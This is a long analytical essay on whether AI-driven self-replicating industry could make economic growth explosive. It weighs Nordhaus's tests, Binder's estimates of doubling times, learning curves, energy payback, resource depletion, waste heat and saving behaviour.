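The economist William Nordhaus proposed several tests of whether growth is about to accelerate. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) models an economy in which computers and software improve quickly and their elasticity of substitution with labour is above 1. In this model, capital's share of income rises towards 100 per cent and growth keeps accelerating. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years.

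If the real economy were on this path, the prices of capital goods should be falling faster and faster relative to other prices. The capital–output ratio, capital's share of income, the share of computers and software in the capital stock, and the growth of productivity and wages should all be rising. In data up to about 2014, only the two shares were rising. Nordhaus calculated that if they kept rising at those rates, economic growth would not reach 20 per cent a year for about a century.

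The price of investment goods relative to consumer goods fell by 2.6 per cent during 2024, compared with an average fall of about 1.8 per cent a year since 2017, according to DiCecio's *Relative Price of Investment Goods*. Some equipment prices have since risen. Industrial equipment prices rose by about 3.4 per cent in the year to mid-2026, roughly in line with general inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Private Domestic Investment* series. Prices of video and computing equipment for consumers rose by 12.2 per cent in the year to July, after falling in the late 2010s. The Minneapolis Fed's *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived* attributes this rise mainly to demand from AI. In October, import prices rose for nearly everything that goes into a data centre, according to Marketplace's *Import prices are up for AI components,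 construction materials, and more* (2026).

Nordhaus's test is therefore negative. But Binder expects prices to rise at the start of an industrial explosion, as investors compete for scarce machines. Rising prices could reflect either a limited boom in data centres or the start of a much larger expansion. The test becomes informative only after new factories have relieved the shortages.

**Capital's share of income.** This test is positive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that labour's share of output in American business outside farming was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of income across the whole economy.

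The remaining 47.3 per cent of business output overstates what machines earn because it includes ordinary profits, and companies' profits per unit of output rose by 18.7 per cent over the year. Even this overstated share is far below the 80 per cent at which growth becomes very fast in Nordhaus's simulation. Capital's share would reach 80 per cent in about 2104 if it kept rising at the rate he measured for business after 2000, 0.42 percentage points a year. That trend would not hold if machines suddenly became able to do most jobs.

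**The capital–output ratio.** Nordhaus found that the ratio of capital to output fell slowly from 1960 to 2012, the last year of his data. Current investment is too small to have changed it much. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* projects that the five largest investors in AI data centres will spend nearly $1 trillion in 2027, up from $200 billion in 2024. A trillion dollars is about 1.4 per cent of the US capital stock, before depreciation. Total private investment is about $5.5 trillion a year and has stayed close to its earlier trend.

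Nordhaus's test, which looks for a rising capital–output ratio, would also give the wrong answer during the expansion that Binder describes, because the ratio would fall. An economy growing at 0.6 a year has a ratio of at most 1.7, below today's 2.4, because it runs its equipment harder and builds little housing.

**Productivity.** Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose by 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2 per cent average since 1947. Real hourly pay rose by only 0.7 per cent over the year. Self-replicating production would have to begin in manufacturing, where the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour fell by 0.1 per cent over the year and has grown by only 0.3 per cent a year since 2019.

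## How much faster new methods and technology could make it

Binder's doubling time of a little over a year assumes that a fully automated economy keeps the production methods of 2017, which suit expensive workers and low interest rates. Full automation would bring cheap labour and high interest rates instead. Robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of today's wage, by Binder's figures, and money tied up in a building could otherwise have doubled within about a year.

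Later in the same work, Binder estimated that the economy could grow at a rate of between 1 and 2 a year, doubling every four to eight months, if firms switched to existing methods that suit the new prices. Like the earlier maximum, this estimate assumes that owners reinvest everything.

### Methods for cheap labour and expensive capital

The safest saving comes from cutting what firms need only because they employ people, such as offices, staff lunches and payroll departments. Removing office and commercial buildings saves the most. Binder kept borderline cases, such as audits and strategy-setting, in the calculation because a firm run by AI would still need them.

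Equipment could also be built to cost less and wear out sooner. Suppose a durable press costs $100,000 and lasts 30 years, and a flimsy one costs $80,000 and lasts 10. At 5 per cent interest, interest and wear come to about $8,300 a year for the durable press and $12,000 for the flimsy one. At 100 per cent, they come to about $103,000 and $88,000, so the flimsy press is the better buy. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine's output in its thirtieth year hardly matters, because the economy is by then about a billion times larger.

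It is hard to know how far this could go. Foundations must still bear their load and cables carry their current. Binder's upper estimates for each kind of equipment came from the AI model Claude and are not based on measurements.

A plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets roughly 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of that gap through better management. But part of the gain would come from saving labour, which would already be cheap by then, so better management would help less than these figures suggest. Firms could also use more robots and less of other equipment. The evidence on how readily they would do so comes from small changes in wages, and the calculation extrapolates from these to a 92 per cent fall.

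### Methods from earlier decades

Old factories are firmer evidence because they ran. If labour were free, the methods of 1947 would allow growth more than twice as fast as those of 2017. A steel mill with many workers and little machinery was wasteful when labour was expensive, but it would suit an economy with plenty of robots.

Binder found 97 goods similar enough to compare across the decades, then used a computer program to choose the cheapest method for each from the 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 tables. Each method came with all the inputs of its year, so an aluminium smelter from 1972 also had to use the builders and law firms of 1972. Robots and computers always came from the 2017 table. The program mostly took heavy industrial goods from the oldest tables and machinery from 1987.

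| Methods, with plants running around the clock | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Those of 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| The same, without offices and other overhead for people | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| Also with better management, shorter-lived equipment and more robots per machine | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
| Older methods for goods measured in physical units, without overhead for people | 1.12 | 7.5 months |
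| Older methods for all 97 goods, with better management and shorter-lived equipment as well | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

The rates include construction lags, assuming robots build as fast as anyone has so far. The rates don't include the rising cost of mining.

The figure of 1.12 is more reliable than those above it because it compares tonnes with tonnes and kilowatt-hours with kilowatt-hours. But a tonne of steel from 1947 is not quite what a modern machine needs. The capital figures for 1947 are also partly reconstructed from the mix of buildings and equipment in 1963. Much of America's capital was old after the Depression and the war, so its recorded value probably understates the cost of rebuilding it, which would make the methods of 1947 look faster than they were.

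### Learning curves

Machines also get cheaper as people make more of them. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aircraft falls as a power of the number built:

cost = B·x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, the number of units made so far, and B and w are constants. Halving the cost takes 1/w doublings of x. If w is 1/3, each doubling cuts the cost by 21 per cent, and three doublings halve it.

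If a machine takes half as much effort to build, existing machines can build twice as many a year, and the growth rate doubles. In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar collected learning-curve estimates for other products because they had no trustworthy curve for robots.

| Product | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
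| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 |

They infer that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. However, the table mixes two measures, because the rows for agriculture, the whole economy and chips give doublings of research effort instead of production. The figures of 3 for the economy and 0.2 for chips are the reciprocals of their returns to research, 1/3 and 5.

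Taken literally, any of these curves implies infinite growth in a finite time. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The second doubling then takes 9.5 months, the third 7.6 months and the fourth 6 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into less than five years. If it takes five doublings to halve the doubling time, they fit into less than eight years.

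The few data on humanoid robots suggest slower learning than ARK's figure. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree sold only 5 humanoids in 2023, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, and 5,632 in the three years to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Over that time, their average price fell from 593,400 to 167,600 yuan (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), halving once for every five and a half doublings of cumulative sales. Part of the fall came from a switch to a smaller model, which makes learning look too fast. But two other factors make it look too slow. Unitree's profit margin rose, so its costs fell further than its prices. It had also already made thousands of four-legged robots, so its real experience doubled far fewer than ten times.

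#### Does production cause the fall in cost?

A learning curve would speed up an automated economy only if making more machines makes them cheaper. Costs might instead fall over time regardless of how many machines are made. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared the two explanations on 62 technologies. Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, gave the best forecasts, but a steady yearly fall in cost did almost as well. Production had grown exponentially in nearly every case, which makes the two patterns look the same. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

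Production data from the Second World War make it possible to separate the effects of experience and time, because military demand drove production up and then down again. Ford's output of one model of armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, yet the hours of work per car kept falling. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, analysed three sets of American wartime records and concluded that experience and time mattered about equally. Their coefficients also show how many doublings of experience alone would halve the cost.

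| Wartime measure | Share of the decline that followed time | Doublings of experience needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per ship, aircraft or vehicle | 33% | 4.6 |
| Contract prices | 54% | 9.4 |
| Unit costs of more than 500 products | 60% | 18 |

Only the first figure falls within Davidson and Hadshar's range. It covers only labour, mostly in aircraft production, which was improving unusually fast. The other two suggest that growth would accelerate much more slowly. But wartime factories mostly built fixed designs, so the figures leave out much of what engineers gain by redesigning a product, and the estimate for contract prices is imprecise. The part of the improvement that came with the passage of time might also speed up if automated research improved technology everywhere.

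Urgency may also raise productivity. Ethan Ilzetzki, an economist at the London School of Economics, found that wartime aircraft plants raised their productivity most when they were short of capacity. They did so by changing their methods, buying more parts from suppliers and reducing absenteeism. In an economy expanding at full speed, nearly every plant would be short of capacity.

Over a long expansion, the final doubling time depends heavily on the choice of curve. Forethought considers a rise in the number of humanoids ever made from fewer than 100,000 in 2025 to 100 trillion, which is about 30 doublings. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every five doublings, it falls to a few days. If it halves after every three, it falls to hours, and if it halves after every one, it falls to less than a second. Nobody could build a robot in less than a second, so the fastest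 curve cannot hold for all 30 doublings. The wartime coefficients give a final doubling time of about four days when based on hours of work, six weeks when based on contract prices and four months when based on unit costs.

All these figures are for robots, but the factories, roads and power lines that robots depend on have their own learning curves. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one essential item improving slowly would hold back the rest. Construction is the largest sector in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so it would have to improve about as quickly as robots do.

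### Delays at high speed

Better machines also raise growth less when the economy is already growing quickly, because construction lags then matter more. With a six-month lag, the earlier formula g = A·e^(−gτ) gives a growth rate of 0.70 a year when each machine builds one more a year (A = 1), and only 1.13 when each builds two (A = 2).

| Machines built per machine per year | Doubling time with no lag | With a one-month lag | With a six-month lag |
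|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 days | 273 days | 360 days |
| 2 | 127 days | 146 days | 223 days |
| 10 | 25 days | 42 days | 95 days |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 13 days | 44 days |

Machines that work 100 times as fast make the economy grow 100 times as fast if there is no lag, but only eight times as fast if the lag is six months. Once machines work 10 times as fast (A = 10), shortening the lag from six months to one month speeds up growth slightly more than making the machines another 10 times as fast.

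Some delays are hard to shorten with extra robots. Concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a batch of advanced chips spends about 90 days in the plant. If the economy doubled every month, chip plants would have to start eight batches for every one they finished. Binder assumes that AI could cut the 90 days to 30, which would reduce the eight batches to two.

### Energy payback time

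An energy system can multiply only as fast as it produces the energy needed to build more of itself. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day, its energy payback time is ten days. Even if all its output goes into making more panels and nothing else limits production, the number of panels can grow by at most 10 per cent a day, so doubling takes at least 6.9 days.

Solar modules now generate the energy needed to make them in much less than a year, according to Ballif (2022). Binder's figure for large solar farms is higher, at 1.6 years, partly because it covers the whole power plant and its supply chain. It also counts only the electricity delivered. The usual method instead counts the fuel that a conventional power station would have burned to generate that electricity, which is a larger amount of energy.

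This is slow enough to hold back an automated economy that gives up fossil fuels. Even without offices and other overhead for people, its maximum growth rate would fall from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, before accounting for construction lags. Binder estimates that, at today's production costs, the resulting doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

#### A solar system that lasts one year

Most of a solar panel's weight is there to protect it from the weather for decades. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only long enough to help build its successors. So Binder, with help from Claude, designed a complete solar power system to last one year and take as little energy as possible to make.

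The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which machines unroll on the ground and staple down. Two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light strongly, turn about a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. A square metre takes 4.1 megajoules to make. At a sunny site it delivers an average of 40 watts, or 3.5 megajoules a day, so in 1.2 days it generates as much energy as was used to make it. Engineers have aimed for such speeds before, as in the 2012 paper *Solar cells with one-day energy payback for the factories of the future*.

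Moving and storing the electricity takes far more energy than making the film. If the system includes batteries for the night and a power line 1,000 kilometres long, the panels account for only 17 per cent of the energy, and the payback time rises to about 10 days.

Building the factories also takes energy, and this matters more when the economy grows quickly. An aluminium smelting cell in this design takes 16 days to use as much energy making metal as went into building it. The energy for building adds little if the cell runs for a year. But when the economy doubles every 13 days, the average cell is only about 19 days old, so building the cells adds some 85 per cent to the energy needed to make aluminium.

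| Solar system | Energy payback time | Fastest doubling, ignoring factories | Counting factories | Counting processing and building delays as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used on the spot, no storage | 1.7 days | 1.2 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Used on the spot, with storage | 4.3 days | 3.0 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| Sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 8.5 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| Sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 7.2 days | 13 days | 16 days |

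The last column assumes that all the factories are next to one another. With up to twelve days of transport and waiting at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time would still be between about ten days and a month.

Better chemistry could improve on this by little more than a factor of three or four. Turning ore into metal takes a minimum amount of energy that no technology can avoid, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. If every material in the design were made with the minimum energy, the payback time at 1,000 kilometres would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4.

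It is less certain that anyone could build the system as designed. Manufacturers do not yet make the two-layer perovskite cells on a large scale, and one battery catalyst that must last a year has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. (Simpler catalysts would waste slightly more of the stored electricity.) Claude also drew up the lists of materials for the factories, which are lighter than today's, but mostly not implausibly so. Present-day aluminium smelters, for instance, take 38 days to pass on the energy that went into them, compared with 16 days for the smelters in the design.

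The result applies only to energy supply, not to the whole economy. With unlimited free energy, Binder's maximum growth rate using existing methods would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains than plastic film and aluminium wire, and Binder thinks they could be the tighter limit. Nobody has worked out a comparable minimum for them. A short payback time also does not determine how many doublings the Earth's energy and minerals would allow.

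### Bacteria, fruit flies and rats

Like bacteria, some animals copy themselves much faster than industry does. With plenty of food and space, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in weeks. Forethought uses such organisms as a rough guide to how fast machines might eventually multiply. It gives more weight to animals with brains because they can respond to their surroundings in complicated ways, as machines that build an economy would have to.

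Small size helps machines replicate faster. A small object has more surface for its volume, so it can take in material faster for its weight, and its parts have less far to move. Feynman's Autofac uses miniature machine tools for this reason, and Feynman suggests that a whole economy of such machines could multiply at miniature scale before building full-sized equipment. Some things do not shrink well, though, and Feynman mentions ovens and electric motors.

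The comparison with animals leaves out closure, because flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, much as von Neumann's floating machine picks finished parts out of its sea. Microalgae are a fairer comparison because they build themselves from light, carbon dioxide, water and minerals. The fastest double every couple of hours. But as Binder points out, algae cannot generate electricity, hold up a large structure or send energy over long distances.

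An organism also makes only more of itself, while an economy needs furnaces, cranes and power plants. Forethought suggests that tiny machines could multiply first and then, on a built-in signal or on instructions from an AI system, build larger and more complex ones. If they doubled every day, there would be a billion times as many after a month. If the building stage then took a year, the first power plants would be finished after thirteen months, although there could be a huge number of them. If the tiny machines needed those power plants to keep multiplying, the year of building would become part of the cycle and slow every later doubling.

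Microscopic machines would also face some of the limits on Binder's solar design. If they stored electricity overnight and sent it across a country, the same physics would limit their batteries and conductors, and their energy supply would still take weeks to double. If they did all their work where the sunlight fell, the main limit would be the thickness of the panels, and energy alone would not rule out doubling in several days.

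## How many doublings the Earth's energy and minerals allow

An economy that doubles every year is about a thousand times its original size after ten years. Unless it becomes more efficient, it then needs a thousand times as much energy and material. For such an economy, the most useful measure of a natural resource is the number of doublings it allows:

doublings = log₂(largest possible use ÷ present use)

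The world's energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. That is an average of 19 trillion watts, or terawatts (TW). Sunlight reaches the Earth's surface at about 94,000 TW, roughly 5,000 times as much. Energy use would equal all of that sunlight after a little over twelve doublings, since twelve doublings multiply it by 4,096.

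### Sunlight

Panels could capture only part of this. If they covered all land, including farms, forests and Antarctica, and produced 40 watts per square metre, as in Binder's one-year design, they would supply about 6,000 TW.

| Energy source | Power | Doublings from today | Years at one doubling a year | Years at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels on a tenth of the land | 600 TW | 5.0 | 5 | 115 |
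| Panels on all land | 6,000 TW | 8.3 | 8 | 190 |
| All sunlight at the surface | 94,000 TW | 12.3 | 12 | 280 |
| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion TW | 44 | 44 | 1,000 |

Covering all the land with solar panels, instead of a tenth of it, would supply ten times as much energy, but an economy that doubles every year would need all of it within three years and four months. The sunlight reaching the Earth's whole surface carries 16 times as much energy as those panels would supply, enough for four more years of growth at that rate.

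These counts start from today's energy supply, about two-thirds of which is lost as heat. Electric motors waste much less than engines, so a unit of electricity can replace up to three units of fuel, which would add up to 1.6 doublings. Better solar panels could add up to another 1.5. Binder's are 25 per cent efficient, and *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* puts the limit for any solar device at about 70 per cent.

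Robots can double many more times than the economy as a whole because there are so few of them now. But each robot needs about 1 kilowatt of power, by Binder's estimate. At that rate, the 100 trillion humanoids that Forethought considered would use 100,000 TW, more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface.

### Oil, gas and coal

Minerals and fossil fuels come from a stock instead of a yearly flow. If a stock would last S years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate g, it lasts only

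ln(1 + g·S)/g years

Iron ore reserves would last 76 years at the present rate of mining, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. If mining doubled every year, they would last less than six years. Known resources, which include ore that is not yet profitable to mine, would last about 320 years at the present rate but less than eight with yearly doubling. Ten times those resources would last eleven years if mining doubled every year.

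The US Geological Survey (USGS 2026) treats reserves as a working inventory whose size depends on drilling costs, taxes, prices and demand. Companies can therefore add to reserves, but according to the formula, even a large addition would make them last only a little longer.

Oil would be the first serious shortage. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a third of the oil used so far, about 500 billion barrels, went into building today's machines, buildings and roads. Building as much again would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned in the meantime. The remaining oil is enough for one doubling of the capital stock, but probably not for two.

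Natural gas would allow about three doublings by the same method, and coal would allow more. The climate would limit their use sooner. Energy use released 35.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, and each trillion tonnes warms the Earth by about 0.45 °C. If emissions doubled every year, six years would add about 3.3 trillion tonnes and warm the Earth by about 1.5 °C. A seventh year would raise that warming to about 3 °C, on top of the warming that has already happened.

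### Metals

People can reuse metals, unlike fuels. Nearly all of the 800 million tonnes of copper ever mined is still in buildings, cables and machines. Doubling the capital stock therefore requires mining roughly that much again, unless builders use other materials.

The remaining ore is poorer. Average copper grades fell from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent today, and halving the grade doubles the rock a mine has to process per tonne of metal. The USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) list lower grades among the reasons for reduced output at several American mines in 2025.

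| Size of the economy | Copper grade in the poorest ore mined | Mining equipment needed per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

The last row is doubtful, as *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges. At today's ratio of copper to output, an economy ten times as large would contain 8,000 million tonnes of copper. Estimates of all the copper left in the ground, including undiscovered deposits, are 5,000–6,000 million tonnes. Copper therefore allows about three doublings unless other materials replace it.

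In richer ores, copper forms distinct mineral grains, which a mill can separate from crushed rock. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that below a grade of about 0.1 per cent, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock. A mine would then have to break down the whole rock chemically, which takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large. Aluminium makes up 8 per cent of the Earth's crust, so its supply depends mainly on energy for smelting. Iron, the main metal in machinery, is also abundant. Even the poorest ores now mined contain about 30 per cent iron, and extracting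 ten times as much would require only about 1.4 times the equipment per tonne.

Solar power needs some much scarcer elements. The table compares the materials needed for Binder's one-year solar power system with present reserves, assuming that none of the reserves go to other uses.

| Element | Power that reserves could support | Doublings from today's energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 60 TW | 1.7 |
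| Iodine | 70 TW | 1.9 |
| Tin | 480 TW | 4.7 |
| Nickel | 540 TW | 4.8 |
| Copper | 1,100 TW | 5.9 |
| Iron | 3,200 TW | 7.4 |

Caesium and iodine, both ingredients of the light-absorbing layer, run out after about two doublings. Iodine is available from brines and, at higher cost, from seawater. Caesium is harder to obtain, but a different recipe for the layer could probably omit it. Because the panels last only a year, the economy would also have to recycle these elements from old panels or use up the reserves again each year.

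Mines can fall behind demand long before the ore runs out. The International Energy Agency's 2026 outlook projects copper deficits through 2035, although The Tribune reports that new projects in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia have improved the prospects. *Acid test*, Mining.com's article on the same outlook, is more pessimistic and describes how Peru's Tia Maria project lost its permit in April and got it back 11 days later. The agency also says that new mines need more capital as ore quality declines.

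### How much depletion slows growth

Binder calculated how much the maximum growth rate falls when mining takes more equipment. The starting rate is 0.79 a year, with plants running around the clock, robots doing the work, and no construction lags.

| Growth rate if mining needs more capital | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas only | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
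| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc only | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores only | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| All mining, oil and gas | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Metals hardly matter, because mining them is a small part of the economy. Binder estimates the realistic loss from poorer metal ores at about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. Oil and gas matter much more. If extracting everything that comes out of the ground took 20 times as much equipment, the economy would need about four years to double.

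Switching from fossil fuels to other energy sources also slows growth. With solar power and four hours of battery storage, the maximum growth rate is 0.37 a year at 2023 costs and 0.45 at the costs forecasters expect for 2030. For nuclear power, the figures are 0.48 and 0.50. The economy would double in about 17 to 22 months instead of 11. These estimates assume a single source powers the whole grid, and they leave out much of the backup and transmission that a real grid would need.

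Each figure is for an economy in which mining costs rise once and then stay constant. In a real expansion, they would rise with every doubling, so growth would slow gradually. The calculation also leaves out harm from production, such as heating the planet or destroying habitats.

### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Today's 19 TW, spread over the Earth's surface, comes to 0.037 watts per square metre, too little to affect the global climate noticeably. The heat can still matter locally, because cities release it over a small area.

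If energy use from sources other than sunlight, such as nuclear power, rose a hundredfold, waste heat would reach about 3.7 watts per square metre. The Earth radiates roughly 3.2 watts per square metre more for each degree of warming, so this heat would directly warm it by about 1.2 °C. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. These feedbacks would raise the warming to about 3 °C, similar to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A hundredfold rise takes 6.6 doublings, and one more doubling would double the warming.

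The physicist Tom Murphy calculated that if energy use kept growing at its past rate of about 2.3 per cent a year, waste heat would make the Earth's surface as hot as boiling water in just over 400 years, or about 13 doublings. UC San Diego notes that Murphy meant this as proof that such growth must end, not as a forecast. Rising temperatures would harm living things much earlier. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) models this harm on an Earth-like planet before it loses its liquid water.

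*Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* cites climate models in which the oceans begin to boil away once the Earth absorbs 10 to 21 per cent more energy than it now does from the Sun. Waste heat would add that much energy after nine or ten doublings, which would take about 300 years at Murphy's growth rate and about a decade in an economy that doubles yearly.

Solar panels avoid most of this problem, because the sunlight they capture would mostly have become heat anyway. But they are darker than the ground they cover. Land reflects about a quarter of the sunlight that falls on it. If panels covered all the land and reflected a tenth, the Earth would absorb roughly 8 watts per square metre more, about twice the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Panels on a tenth of the land would add about 0.8 watts per square metre. Reflective surfaces elsewhere could offset some of this.

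### Land for other uses

Farming occupies nearly half of the world's habitable land and forests cover much of the rest, so people could not live on Earth if panels covered all the land to generate 6,000 TW. Covering only a tenth of the land would still provide 600 TW, about 30 times today's energy. This lower limit allows 3.3 fewer doublings, which is little more than three years of growth at one doubling a year.

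Mining would also do damage. A tonne of copper comes from 200 tonnes of ore at a grade of 0.5 per cent, and from about 670 tonnes at 0.15 per cent. If grades fell that far, producing ten times as much copper a year would mean digging, crushing and dumping 33 times as much ore. Some mining could move to the deep sea, where one area of the Pacific holds more nickel and cobalt than all reserves on land. Nobody had mined there commercially by 2025, and regulators had not yet finished writing the rules.

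### The S-shaped curve

Ecologists often describe growth towards a limit with the logistic equation:

dN/dt = R·N·(1 − N/K)

N is the number of animals or, in this case, machines. R is the growth rate when there is plenty of room, and K, the carrying capacity, is the largest number the surroundings can support. When N is small, the bracketed term is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As N approaches K, the term shrinks toward zero and growth slows, so a graph of N over time is S-shaped.

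Suppose machines double every year at first and have room for eight doublings, or 256 times their original number.

| Share of the carrying capacity in use | Years from the start | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 | 62% |
| 50% | 8.0 | 35% |
| 90% | 11.2 | 7% |
| 99% | 14.6 | 0.7% |

When 90 per cent of the room for growth is still free, the economy is growing almost as fast as at the start. Little more than six years later, only 10 per cent is free and growth has slowed to a rate close to that of today's fast-growing countries. People would have little warning if they waited for growth to slow before deciding how much land or energy to leave unused.

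A real expansion might not settle so smoothly. If it relied on a stock such as gas, output could overshoot and then fall when the stock ran low. Construction lags make overshooting more likely, because builders would start plants for an economy several times larger than the existing one. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, most output is buildings, machines and the metals for them. Once growth stopped, the economy would need only enough of these to replace what wore out, and the industries that make them would have to shrink or switch to other products.

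Freitas and Merkle add that geometry can end exponential growth even when materials remain. If factories stand still and each copy has to sit beside its parent, those in the middle soon run out of room and only those at the edge can go on copying. The number of factories then grows with the square of time. In one layout of square factories, there are 148 after ten generations, compared with 1,024 if the number had doubled each generation. Moving new factories to distant sites postpones the problem until those sites fill up.

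### Expansion into space

Industry in space could use far more sunlight and would not heat the planet, unless it sent the energy back to Earth. The Sun's total output would allow much more growth, but an economy that kept doubling every year would need all of it after 44 years.

Beyond the Sun, distance becomes the constraint. Freitas and Merkle describe self-copying probes that spread outwards in all directions. However quickly the probes copy themselves, they cannot reach new places faster than they can travel. If they travel at speed V, and each unit of space contains d usable sites, then after t years they can have reached at most

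(4/3)·π·(V·t)³·d

sites. The volume grows with the cube of time, so its growth rate is 3/t and falls every year. After a century of expansion it is 3 per cent a year, and after a thousand years 0.3 per cent. Faster probes would reach more stars by any given date, but the growth rate would fall in the same way.

Expanding into space could eventually make the economy vastly larger, but it could not keep the doubling time short. Even at the speed of light, probes could reach only about 15,000 stars in a century. If each star supplied as much energy as the Sun, that would allow fewer than 14 further doublings, whereas doubling every year would require 100. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, so the actual number of doublings would be smaller.

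### Growth in value without more material

Economic growth is measured in value, which can rise while physical output stays the same. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* gives the example of television, which lets millions of people watch a game played on one court. Many economists argue that growth could therefore continue on a fixed supply of energy and materials.

Between 1965 and 2020, world population grew by 1.54 per cent a year and income per person by 1.73 per cent, while energy use grew by 2.07 per cent, so output per unit of energy rose by 1.2 per cent a year. If that continued, a constant population could become 1.2 per cent richer each year without using more energy, and its income would double every 58 years.

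Longer-term forecasts depend on guesses about research. In the same paper's model, a small change in how quickly new ideas become harder to find determines whether waste heat limits growth in under 200 years or never. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* (2025) models the damage from heat directly and finds that growth can last only if people address that damage.

Efficiency gains at the past rate would barely affect a rapid expansion. At 1.2 per cent a year, efficiency would rise by 13 per cent in ten years, or about a sixth of one doubling, while the machine economy doubled ten times. Automated research might raise efficiency much faster, but the number of machines would still be limited if they remained physical objects that needed power.

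After the economy reached that ceiling, growth would have to come from better designs, software and services. How much people might value these has no obvious physical limit, but it is less clear that value could rise a thousandfold while energy and materials stayed fixed. Spending on physical goods would have to shrink to a tiny share of income, or their prices would have to rise, in which case owners of land and energy would collect much of the gain. This growth would also no longer depend on machines copying themselves, so the doubling times for self-replicating industry could not be used to predict its speed.

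## Whether people would save, buy and permit enough

The Earth has room for an automated economy to double several times. For that growth to happen, owners would have to reinvest much of what their machines produced, someone would have to want the output, and governments would have to let firms build.

### The Ramsey rule

With plants running around the clock, Binder's maximum growth rate of 0.59 a year assumes that nobody consumes anything. To estimate how much people would consume, *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a rule that the mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out in 1928. It has two parameters:

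- η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When consumption rises by 1 per cent, the value of one more unit falls by η per cent.
- ρ is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, because they are impatient or may not live to see it.

If consumption grows at a rate g, the value of an extra unit falls by ρ + ηg each year. Saving is worthwhile as long as its return, r, is higher than that. But saving more also makes consumption grow faster, so people increase their saving only until the two are equal. This gives

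g = (r − ρ)/η

In an economy of self-replicating machines, the return on capital, r, is also the maximum growth rate, reached only if people consume nothing. In Binder's example, consumption lowers growth from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, so the economy doubles every 2.2 years instead of every 1.2. The results match a ρ, the rate at which people discount future wellbeing, of about 10 per cent a year, and an η, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, of about 1.5. With those values, people would reinvest a little over half of what remained after replacing worn-out machines.

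The table shows the doubling time for other values, again starting from 0.59.

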